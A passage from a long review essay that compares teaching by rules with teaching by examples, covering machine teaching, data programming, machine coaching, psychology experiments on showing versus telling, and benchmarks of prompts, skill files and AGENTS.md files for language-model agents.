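The analogy also suggests how to manage large projects. Simard and colleagues asked dozens of software engineers whether they could program the game Tetris within a month. All said they could program it, and their answers about the deadline ranged from "I think so" to surprise that it would take more than two days. A handful of machine learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a computer to recognise kitchen utensils in that time. Simard and colleagues attributed the engineers' confidence to their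 habit of splitting a problem into modules that they can test separately. The anecdote is suggestive at best, because the two tasks differ in more than the method. Tetris has exact rules that anyone can write down, but there are no such rules for recognising a utensil.

A compiler also preserves a program's meaning, whereas a learning algorithm has to fill in whatever the labels don't specify. Retraining after a small edit can therefore change how the classifier labels pages the teacher never touched. Separate sub-concepts make such a fault easier to trace but don't prevent it. Simard and colleagues said the principles had worked in two Microsoft products, the language-understanding service LUIS and Bing Local, but gave no measurements.

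### When the teacher changes their mind

The best evidence for splitting a concept into parts comes from research on labelling. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category shifts as they label examples. In a test reported in slides titled *better machine learning through data*, nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert's second labels matched the first on 81.7% of the pages, a change of about 37 labels. The change was statistically significant for six of the nine.

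To reduce inconsistent labelling, Kulesza and colleagues let people sort items into groups as they labelled them. In five experiments, people who did this labelled more consistently than people using the traditional method. If all the botanical gardens are in one group, the labeller can see the earlier decision and apply it again, or reverse it for the whole group.

Simard and colleagues extend this to the classifier itself. If botanical gardens are a separate sub-concept, the teacher only has to change that sub-concept's relation to "gardening", however many labels there are. But this works only if the teacher has already separated the right sub-concept. A teacher who later decides to include botanical gardens that run pruning classes has to split the sub-concept and label more pages.

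### Rules that write labels

Simard's teacher still labels pages one at a time. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (*Data Programming*, 2016) instead ask experts to write labelling functions, which are short programs that either label a page or abstain. One might label a page "gardening" if it mentions both soil and pruning, and another might label any page that sells tickets "not gardening". The functions can be wrong and can contradict each other. The system runs them over a large unlabelled collection, estimates how accurate each one is, combines their labels into a probability for every page, and trains an ordinary classifier on those probabilities.

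The system can estimate these accuracies without any correct labels, because rules that are usually right tend to agree. Suppose there are two possible labels, no rule abstains, and the rules make their mistakes independently. If rule $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, and rules $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $p_{ij}$ of the pages, then

$$2p_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

Three rules give three of these equations, enough to find three accuracies. Suppose the first rule agrees with each of the others on 66% of pages, and those two agree with each other on 58%. If all three do better than chance, the first must be right 90% of the time and the others 70%. If the two labels are also equally common, a page that gets a yes from the first rule and a no from the other two has about a 62% probability of being about gardening, although a majority vote would have excluded it. Real rules often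 make the same mistakes, so users can also tell the system which rules depend on each other.

In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) tested the approach with biomedical researchers at a workshop. The task was to find pairs of spouses in news articles. After a day of instruction that included two and a half hours for writing rules, the 14 participants trained classifiers with an average F1 score of 30.4. F1 runs up to 100 and combines the share of true pairs found with the share of reported pairs that are true. Classifiers trained on seven hours' worth of hand labels, or about 2,500 each, averaged 20.9. The participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and only eight of the 14 matched or beat the classifiers trained on hand labels.

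The classifier can also learn to work on data that the rules can't be applied to. In another test, radiologists helped write rules about the text of X-ray reports, and the team used the resulting labels to train a classifier on the X-ray images. It scored 72.0, compared with 76.2 for a classifier trained on hand labels, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

### Explanations in ordinary English

Labelling functions usually require some programming. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) let annotators write sentences instead, such as "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." A simple parser turns each sentence into several candidate rules. The system discards any rule that gives the wrong label for the example the annotator was explaining, gives every example the same label, or duplicates another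 rule. The remaining rules label a large collection of examples, as in data programming.

| Task | F1 from 30 explanations | F1 from 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses in news articles | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Proteins affected by certain enzymes | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

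Hancock and colleagues describe this as training classifiers 5 to 100 times faster, but those figures compare the number of explanations with the number of labels. Collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels, so the speedup in time is about half as large. On the protein task it was only about two and a half times, and a classifier trained on 1,000 labels scored ten points higher than one trained with the explanations. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) cites a study with a broadly similar result, in which adding one explanation helped about as much as adding 13 to 30 labelled examples.

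People's explanations were useful even though they weren't especially accurate. In one case, changing "person 1" to "person 2" in an annotator's rule raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 66.2%. A perfect parser would have improved the average F1 score by only 0.2 points. The explanations were used to produce training data, so the final classifier did not have to follow them exactly. It also learned phrases that nobody had mentioned, such as "could produce a" between a chemical and a disease, and scored 4.3 points higher than the combined rules alone.

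Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, questioned how much effort this family of methods saves. The more sophisticated methods relied on correctly labelled examples for tuning. Across eight data sets, training directly on those examples usually worked better once there were more than about ten per category. Without correct labels for tuning, the sophisticated methods barely improved on the raw votes of the rules.

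Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced that result but attributed it to the data sets, which mostly had few categories and needed little expertise. They then tried harder tasks. For banking queries with 77 possible intents, a model trained only on hand labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match one that also used written rules. For unfair clauses in terms of service, where a law student wrote the rules, 200 labels weren't enough to do so.

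The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. A thousand labels for 77 intents is about 13 per intent, close to the earlier threshold. In the contracts data, over 90% of the sentences belong to one category, so 200 labels would include fewer than 20 examples from all the other categories combined. Rules seem to help most when there are many categories or the important ones are rare. A teacher who chooses examples also saves the most in these cases. Both studies mainly fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that is small by present standards and can't follow written instructions, so they don't show how current models compare.

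### Correcting decisions as they come up

All these methods depend on experts being able to state what they know. This was the weak point of expert systems, the rule-based programs that many AI researchers worked on in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers had to get the rules from specialists through long interviews, a step that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Non-specialists have similar difficulty. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) observes that complete guidelines for labelling workers are often impractical to write, even for concepts that seem simple. According to *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* (Možina, 2018), experience shows that experts can't provide all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some of the machine's results first.

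Machine coaching starts from those results. *Machine Coaching* (Michael, 2019) describes an assistant that handles phone calls. It silences the phone whenever its rules forbid interrupting the user, which at first means between midnight and 6 a.m. and during meetings at work. When it silences a call from the user's spouse, the user asks why, and the assistant lists the rules it applied. The user objects that the spouse may always interrupt. The assistant adds this as a new rule, which overrides the earlier ones wherever they conflict.

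An assistant that learned only from the user's behaviour would need to see several such calls, and could still draw the wrong conclusion. If the spouse happened to call only at night during an overseas trip, dropping the ban on night-time calls would fit the evidence just as well. The objection settles this at once. But although the user was thinking of a meeting, the spouse's calls will now also ring at 3 a.m. If the user doesn't want that, they have to object again.

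A related method, argument-based machine learning, attaches a reason to an example from the start. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a bean labelled black "because small bean". In coaching, the reason depends on what the machine has just got wrong, so the coach doesn't have to anticipate every case. Michael proves that coaching is efficient when the coach's rules have a clear order of priority. After a manageable number of rounds, the machine will very probably make decisions that the coach rarely objects to. Those decisions may still be wrong, because the coach may be mistaken. Michael recommends coaching for everyday tasks in which preferences are personal, people can put their reasons into words, and errors do little harm.

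The main experiment in *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches* (Markos, Thoma and Michael, 2022) used algorithms instead of human coaches. The algorithms coached a learner towards 132 artificial sets of rules, and about 10 to 20 pieces of advice were enough for fairly high performance. The best coaches were decision trees that had themselves learned from up to 700 labelled cases. Markos and colleagues explain that they didn't use people because most aren't fluent in the formal logic the system uses, nobody can check the result against a policy that exists only in someone's head, and people tire. These are sensible reasons to start with simulations, but a practical system would face the same obstacles.

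### What deep learning replaced

Coaching eases the bottleneck, but features written by hand may also be unnecessary, because deep learning systems find their own in large data sets. Ratner and colleagues say in *Snorkel* that this removed what used to be the most time-consuming part of development. Images and language also vary too much for simple rules to capture. Simard and colleagues themselves saw no need for a machine teacher in vision, speech and other fields with abundant labels.

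Learned features solve the problem of feature blindness much better than word lists do. A modern network can easily tell a rose-growing guide from a visitor page. But the owner still has to decide whether the visitor page should count as gardening, divide the concept in the right places, and check the result on difficult cases. A design that Michael described in *ERCIM News* uses both approaches. A neural network recognises basic concepts, and a set of rules that a person can coach combines them into decisions. The coach can challenge the reasons for a decision even when the decision is correct.

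Zhang and colleagues say that frameworks for turning rules into labels are widely used in industry and research. Machine coaching remains closer to a research programme. Michael wrote in 2026 that the question of how a system should keep track of instructions from several people over a long period was still largely unexplored. New tools for interactive teaching have continued to appear. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) introduces one called Mocha, which generates altered versions of examples for the teacher to label.

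Hand-written features matter least now, since a model can take the definition of a sub-concept as prose. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) examines how experts define subjective categories of images. They usually split the concept into simpler parts, then search for borderline images and revise the definition, much as Simard and colleagues recommended. The researchers also tested how well definitions developed with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash work with other models, which resembles the old idea of source code that any compiler can use. The experts found gaps in their definitions far more easily by looking at borderline images than by thinking about the concept in the abstract, so a teacher may need examples to write a good definition even when the learner accepts one in words.

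## Do people learn a concept better by being told or by being shown?

Most of the learning programs described so far could not use an ordinary explanation, but people can learn from both explanations and examples. Psychologists can therefore teach the same concept both ways and compare the results. In their experiments, explanations work better when the concept is complicated and the teacher and learner can both name the features that define it, while demonstrations work better when the teacher can't see those features.

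### Passing on a concept in a chat

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, recruited 224 people online and put them in pairs to learn about made-up species. One person in each pair, the teacher, clicked on 50 pictures of creatures to find out which ones belonged to the species. The teacher then explained the species to the other person, the student, in a chat where both could write whatever they liked. Each of them then separately picked out the members of the species from 50 new pictures, without access to the chat. Each pair did this for five species from a pool of 50. The easiest membership rules used a single feature, such as bugs without wings, and others combined several, such as flowers with purple petals or thorns.

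The students never saw a labelled creature, but on average their accuracy was only 5.3 percentage points below their teachers'. Pairs also spent an average of 57 seconds less on their messages about a species than the teacher had spent studying the pictures. This time saving is less certain than the accuracy result because, as Chopra and colleagues acknowledge, teachers had to click on all 50 creatures even if they had worked out the rule after ten. The researchers also counted only the time people spent writing messages, not reading them.

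The students also learned their teachers' mistakes. On average, a student disagreed about 11 of the 50 test creatures with their own teacher, about 13.5 with other teachers of the same species, and about 20 with teachers picked at random from the whole experiment. A student who had seen some labelled creatures could have noticed that the teacher was wrong. Michael sees the lack of this check as the weakness of learning from instruction alone.

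About half of the teachers' messages about the species stated a generalisation, rather than describing the creatures they had seen one by one or telling the student what to click on. The most common type was a generic sentence, such as "they have saber teeth", which describes a kind without specifying how many of its members it applies to. Sentences with words like "all", "most" or "some" were the next most common. They outnumbered generic sentences only for either-or rules, perhaps because "they have purple petals" is misleading if some members have thorns instead.

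The students fell furthest behind when a few teachers didn't use the obvious word. One teacher described bugs without wings as "like a worm", and another described thorns as "sharp edge branches".

The experiment compares an explanation with a mostly random sample of creatures. A fairer test would let the teacher choose creatures that make the rule clear.

### Telling and showing in the same game

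Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, ran such a test as an online game for two. The objects in the game are pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds, as in the set discussed earlier. Collecting an object gains a point for half of the kinds and loses a point for the other half. The learner sees the objects but not their values, and has eight seconds to steer a character around and collect some. The teacher sees the values too. After each round, the teacher either writes messages to the learner or replays the round while the learner watches. After ten rounds, the learner gives the value of each kind.

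The first experiment, which 416 people completed, used concepts at three levels of complexity. The simplest depended on one feature, such as colour. Intermediate concepts combined two, so a teacher might write "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The most complex depended on all three features. Learners did worse on more complex concepts with either method, but their results fell more steeply when they learned from demonstrations.

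Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. Their rules were slightly simpler overall than those of the other learners, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Learners in both groups simplified the most complex concept, but mainly those who had watched demonstrations simplified the intermediate one, "filled pink and hollow blue", where the mistake was more serious. A rule about a single feature can give the right value for six of the eight kinds under the most complex concept, but for only four under the intermediate one. That is no better than guessing, because colour doesn't help someone who ignores whether the shape is filled.

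Sumers and colleagues suspected that language had an advantage because words like "pink" refer to a feature, whereas a demonstration can only involve particular objects. In a second experiment, with 568 people, they hid the colours, shapes and fills from some teachers, who could see only where the objects were and what they were worth. These teachers had to write messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", which were little use in the next round, when the objects had moved. On the intermediate concept, these teachers' learners did much worse than those whose teachers could see everything. On the simplest concept, they worked out the rule but collected fewer points along the way than learners who watched demonstrations.

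Hiding the features made little difference to teachers who gave demonstrations, because they mostly just played well, which required only the values. 75% of their replays earned the highest possible score. These teachers found the job easy, but their learners found the game hard at the intermediate level. A demonstration leaves most of the effort of finding the rule to the learner. Teachers and learners who used messages both found the game easy when the teacher could see the features and hard when the teacher couldn't.

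The results of an earlier version of the game were less favourable to language. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used objects worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's shape determined whether it was good, bad or worthless, and its colour determined how good or bad it was. The learners' average scores were as follows.

| How the teacher taught | Teacher could see colours and shapes | Teacher could see only the values |
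|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without any teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes were practically no help. Even when the teacher could see everything, messages led to about the same score as demonstrations. These messages made learning more precise, since only learners who received them gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape. But many of the teachers described that combination straight away and mentioned only much later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Learners who watched demonstrations had a rougher but more complete idea of what to collect. The researchers suggest demonstrating the general behaviour first and then correcting the details in words.

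In both games, messages went only from teacher to learner, so learners couldn't ask questions. Teachers also couldn't talk while demonstrating, which cooks and music teachers often do. The experiments therefore probably underestimate what people can achieve by combining the two methods. They also cover only concepts that can be described briefly in familiar words. A later section looks at skills that can't be described this way.

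### Showing is different from doing

Most demonstrators in these games played for the highest score, even in the 2020 version, where their own points didn't count. This may not be the best way to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues compare two sets of examples of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Someone drawing even numbers at random is equally likely to produce either set. But a learner who saw only the first might think that "even number" means "the number 2". A helpful teacher chooses examples that rule out other concepts, as the second set does.

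Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this with actions by having participants move around a grid with three possible goals. They asked some to reach a particular goal and others to show a partner which goal it was. Suppose the goal is in the upper right and another possible goal is in the lower right. Going right and then up leaves an observer unsure until the turn, but going up first rules out the lower goal at once. Participants who were showing the goal took these more informative routes on about 1.8 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it. They did so even though the partner would see them enter the goal anyway.

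In a second experiment, the grid had coloured tiles, and people lost points on some colours. People doing the task took an efficient route to the end, while people showing it made detours over several safe colours, and some went back and forth across the border between two of them. On average, people showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people doing it.

The researchers then gave both kinds of route to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The algorithm inferred the value of the colours more accurately from the people who were showing, although it was designed to learn from people who are simply doing a task. A learner that copied the movements exactly would gain less, because it would also copy the loops.

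### What a learner can infer from a teacher's choice

A learner who knows that a teacher chose an example can get more out of it. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two linked formulas:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

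Here $h$ is a concept, $d$ is a set of examples, and $P(h)$ is how likely the learner thought the concept was before seeing the examples. On the left, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the right concept. The number $\alpha$ sets how strong this preference is, and when it is zero the teacher picks at random from the true examples. On the right, the learner considers how likely a teacher would be to choose these examples for each concept.

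Suppose the concept is either "even numbers" or "multiples of four", with equal probability, and the teacher may give either 2 or 4 as an example. A teacher who means "multiples of four" has to give 4, while one who means "even numbers" and picks at random gives 4 half the time. A learner who sees a 4 should therefore give "multiples of four" a probability of 2/3.

With $\alpha=1$, the teacher takes the learner's reasoning into account. If the concept is "even numbers", the example 2 would make the learner certain of it, while 4 would give it a probability of only 1/3, so the teacher chooses 2 three times as often as 4. A learner who knows this and sees a 4 raises the probability of "multiples of four" to 4/5, because a helpful teacher who meant "even numbers" would probably have said 2. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise it to 6/7, then 8/9, approaching certainty. Shafto and colleagues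 don't claim that people go through these rounds mentally, only that they reach similar conclusions.

To test this, the researchers showed 84 people three cards with lines of different lengths and asked which other lines belonged to the same category. Some sets of cards were random, and people had chosen others to teach the category. Regardless of the cards' real source, the researchers varied what they told learners about where the cards came from. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lines, whether or not one had. That inference is sensible because a teacher would want to show how far the category extends, and nearly half of the people who chose cards for teaching picked one short, one medium and one long line.

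The results for the game with a hidden rectangle were more mixed. When learners saw two points inside the rectangle and believed that a teacher had picked them, they drew a rectangle with the points near its corners, while people who had picked the points themselves didn't. But when one point was inside and one outside, learners drew the rectangle with the inside point near a corner only if they had played the teacher first. They may have needed practice at teaching to work out what a teacher would do.

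In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught text patterns by giving strings that did or didn't match. Their examples came in clusters, and a learner that recognises the clusters can learn much faster. Ordinary learning algorithms miss this kind of information because they usually treat examples as independent draws whose order doesn't matter.

### When the teacher leaves something out

Learners who assume that the teacher has shown them everything important can also miss things. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up and play notes, and had a hidden mirror. An adult showed one group the squeak and said, "This is how my toy works!" With a second group, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident. With a third, she gave the same demonstration as the first but then said she had to leave to take care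 of something. A fourth group saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy on their own. Those who had received the full lesson found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions, compared with between 1.15 and 1.3 in the other groups.

The taught children were wrong about the toy, but their reasoning was sound, because a helpful adult who knew about the light would have shown it to them. The drawback of efficient teaching is that learners stop looking for anything the teacher forgot to mention or didn't know.

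The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely explain children's response to teaching with a theory called natural pedagogy. They propose that signals such as eye contact and the child's own name activate special ways of learning. Shafto and colleagues describe a supporting experiment with ten-month-old infants. An adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container and then, in full view, hid it under another. Infants often kept searching under the first container, but they made this mistake less often when the adult didn't call their name or look back and forth between them and the container. The infants who received these signals may have taken the game as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

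Bonawitz and colleagues propose instead that the signals matter because they usually mean a helpful person has chosen what to show. Children who saw the interrupted demonstration explored widely, even though it included the same signals as the full lesson. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after one given to an adult. Signals directed at the child can't explain this, but it makes sense if children assume that other children know about as much as they do. But these children were at least four years old, so infants could still start with an inborn response to the signals and learn the reasoning later.

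### Following new instructions at the first attempt

People can often perform a new task correctly straight after hearing or reading how to do it. Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012), in *Rapid instructed task learning*, named this ability and reviewed the research on it. In one experiment, researchers combined 12 simple rules into 64 tasks. One task was to press a key with the left index finger if the answer to "is it sweet?" was the same for two words. People were right about 90% of the time on their first attempt at a task.

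Cole and colleagues illustrate the advantage of words with the instruction "lift the red items". Someone teaching this by example might lift a red dotted hat, a red dotted shirt, a red striped shoe and a red striped ball. After the shirt, the rule could still be "lift red dotted clothes", and after the shoe it could be "lift red clothes". The instruction rules out both possibilities immediately. Cole and colleagues also point out that language isn't essential, since people assemble furniture from diagrams without words.

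The ability has limits. According to *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions)* (2019), it appears mostly in fairly simple tasks that combine a few familiar elements in a new way, and it depends on working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once. The role of familiar elements fits the earlier point that instructions rely on what the recipient already knows. Understanding an instruction is also not enough to carry it out, since some patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, can understand and remember instructions but cannot act on them.

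Other primates learn new tasks much more slowly. In one study that Cole and colleagues discuss, macaque monkeys needed about 20 attempts to reach 90% accuracy on simple new links between pictures and eye movements, even after months of training on the format of the task. But Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, correctly carried out 70% to 74% of new requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles", about as many as a two-and-a-half-year-old child.

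The comparison with macaques does not isolate the effect of instruction, because the people were told what to do while the monkeys received only feedback. Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, had both species work out a changing rule from feedback alone. Well-trained monkeys found the rules quickly, but people were still three times faster. Part of the human advantage therefore does not depend on instructions.

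Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, proposes that evolution gave people a bias towards treating language as a guide to action. He compares this bias to the fine-tuning that teaches a language model to follow instructions. He cites as evidence natural pedagogy, the bonobo Kanzi, and an experiment in which children copied an adult's unnecessary actions while chimpanzees skipped them. He also notes that dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, which he attributes to domestication.

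Kumar presents no new experiment to test this hypothesis. The example of dogs suggests that selection can make a species more responsive to human signals, but not that it did so in our ancestors. Language, a large working memory and years of schooling could also explain why people follow instructions well, without a separate bias. Cole and colleagues leave open how much evolution favoured the ability itself and how much it favoured related ones. Kumar predicts that briefly disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex while someone receives instructions will impair performance on new tasks but not on well-practised ones. A positive result would show that new and practised tasks depend on the brain differently, but that difference could have arisen without a special bias.

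### From a stated rule to a practised skill

A person who has just heard a rule has to keep it in mind while applying it. In this respect the rule is like text in a language model's prompt. A patient known as H.M., who could not form new long-term memories, could still follow the rules of an unfamiliar drawing task.

With practice, people need to pay less attention to the rule. *Initial learning in the brain* (2024) reports that people learn links between a stimulus and a response as soon as they are told them, and become fluent within a few practice trials. In brain scans from the experiment with 64 tasks, activity during a new task spread from the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex towards the front. Cole and colleagues interpret this as the brain combining separate rules, such as "is it sweet?" and "are they the same?", into one task. During a practised task, activity spread the other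 way, as if people were recalling the whole task first and then using it to set up the individual steps.

People can gain some of this fluency without practice. *Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice* (2014) describes experiments in which people learn, for instance, to press one key for letters from the first half of the alphabet and another for the rest. Distracting letters appear on either side of the target, and some call for the wrong key. Research of this kind has found that instructions alone can produce automatic responses on the first trial.

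Practice also reduces activity in the left prefrontal cortex, which could mean that the region does the same work more efficiently or that it does less work. Jansma, van Raalten and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice*, used magnetic pulses to interfere with the region and concluded that it does less work. They studied tasks in which the correct response to each stimulus stays the same. If the rule kept changing, people would have to keep consulting the latest version.

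## What do rules and examples each add in a language model's prompt?

A language model that has only been pretrained can't reliably follow instructions, because it has learned only to continue text. Given "Name three plants that grow in shade", it might add another quiz question, since questions often come in lists. Kumar notes that such models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, could do a new task after a few examples but couldn't follow arbitrary instructions.

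Developers teach a model to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning it on many pairs of an instruction and a good response. The pairs cover varied tasks, such as translation, arithmetic and answering questions. Afterwards the model can also carry out instructions for tasks that weren't in the collection, sometimes as well as a larger untuned model or one given examples in its prompt. The model learns to do what the text asks from the pairs, without being given that as a rule, so its ability to learn from a statement comes from training on examples.

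### What a few examples can convey

In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved cases in the prompt before the new one. For example, a prompt might contain three web pages, each followed by "gardening" or "not gardening", and then a fourth page. The solved cases show that the answer should be a short label with no explanation. If both labels appear, the cases also show the possible answers. How much they show about which label a page should get depends on the pages chosen. Two pages about roses and one about football don't show whether a page about botanical gardens should be labelled "gardening".

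Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested how well instructions and examples convey a format. They gave multiple-choice questions to 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and told them to pick the correct option and respond with only its label. The labels were numbers, letters or Roman numerals, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label exactly. Lim and Lim then tried removing the instruction (for 17 of the models) and adding three solved questions. These are the average results on the harder of their two question sets, with changes in percentage points.

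| Option labels | Accuracy with the instruction | Change without the instruction | Change with three examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 35.5% | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Letters | 22.3% | −2.9 | +3.1 |
| Roman numerals | 20.2% | −8.5 | +3.3 |

Removing the instruction caused a statistically significant drop in performance with all three kinds of label, but adding examples made no significant difference with any of them. The effect of examples varied widely by model and kind of label, though 15 of the 20 models had a higher mean score with them. Adding examples raised the score of one Llama model with 8 billion weights by 27 points when the labels were letters, but lowered it by 14 when they were numbers. A smaller Llama model did worse with examples for every kind of label.

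The examples could add little, because they demonstrated a format that the instruction had already named, and a solved question about one subject doesn't supply the answer to a question about another. They did help some models follow the instruction. The share of answers that used a permitted label rose from 51% to 58% for letters and from 44% to 56% for Roman numerals, though these increases weren't significant either. All the models were open models that Lim and Lim had compressed to run on a single graphics card, so the failure rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

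### A grammar book with and without its examples

Translation is a harder test because the model must learn the mapping between languages as well as the format. Kalamang is a newly documented language that is practically absent from pretraining text, but it has a 500-page grammar book. An earlier benchmark, *Machine Translation from One Book*, had suggested that a model could learn to translate Kalamang with this book in its prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book was responsible for this result. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below measure overlap with a correct translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

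| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| A few examples chosen to match the words in each sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

The examples did better than the explanations while taking up less than a quarter of the space. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples, but the gap shrank to 0.7 once Aycock and colleagues set out the example sentences neatly with word-by-word notes. Across all prompts, the score depended closely on how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt. The explanations gave no significant benefit beyond supplying more of those words.

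Explanations lowered the score for translating into Guarani, a language the model already knew a little, from 26.6 with no material to 19.3. With examples, the score was 25.8. For Nepali the differences were small. The researchers also fine-tuned a much smaller translation model on the Kalamang sentences. After about an hour of training on one graphics card, it scored 34.2 for translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

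A sentence from the book helps explain the result. In Kalamang, "the dog ate the fish" begins *bal se sor=at na*. The model can learn from a grammatical rule that *at* marks the object, but it also has to know that *bal* means "dog" and *sor* means "fish". No general rule supplies those meanings, just as no short name could identify an arbitrary rule among the 256 in the eight-object case. The model has to learn vocabulary word by word, which it can do from example sentences.

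Aycock and colleagues also tried tasks that depend more on grammar, such as telling a genuine sentence from a scrambled one. The book's explanations were again less useful than its examples, by up to 18 points. Adding a structured list of the language's features, such as its word order, to the examples did help slightly, raising accuracy by up to three points on scrambled sentences and by less than one point on labelling the parts of words. The book's author was writing for linguists rather than learners. The study shows only that one older model couldn't do much with one kind of explanation, not that models can't learn from rules.

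### Instructions written for agents

People also write instructions for language models, many of them for agents, which are models that work through a task in steps by running commands and editing files. A skill file describes how to do a certain kind of task, and may come with scripts, templates and worked examples. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such files on 87 tasks in eight fields, with 18 combinations of model and agent software. The average success rate was 33.9% without skill files and 50.5% with files that people had written. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

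The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models have been trained on much relevant text. Compact and standard files added about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation added 0.7. In the audit of the ten most successful cases, the useful content was often a detail the agent couldn't have guessed, such as a quirk in a data source or a required file format.

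The guidance made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some files prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, and others replaced a better method that the model would have used by default. When models wrote their own files before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no files in the three combinations tested. Some of these files contained confidently stated errors, and sometimes the agent never found the file it had written.

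The average gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which the skill files made no measurable difference, and they supplied files that suited each task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from tests that supply suitable files, whereas a working agent has to choose from whatever is installed. Li and colleagues' files also mix rules with examples and ready-made code, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

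Repository instructions, which tell an agent about a particular software project in files with names like AGENTS.md, have a weaker record. More than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file. An example in *Agent READMEs* (2025) has 21 lines, covering commands, code style and folder layout. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 programming tasks from projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files that a model had written lowered it by 2%, also within the range of chance, and increased costs by 23%.

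The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But general descriptions of the project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner, and the extra testing and searching they did because of the instructions cost money. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness in three projects, although its data could rule out only gains above about 10 to 15 points.

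An instruction may help only when it supplies something the model lacks, which would explain the difference between skill files and repository files. An agent can learn how a project is organised by reading the code, but it can't work out an undocumented file format. The measure of success also matters, because Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program passed its tests. A rule about code style could work perfectly without affecting that score.

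### Learning unfamiliar rules from the prompt

The instructions in repository files are for familiar actions, such as running tests. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on rules they couldn't have seen in pretraining, including the laws of fictional countries, invented programming languages and manuals for products that don't exist. Each of its 1,899 tasks has requirements written by an expert, about 17 on average, and an answer must meet all of them. The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%, so the models were learning from what they read.

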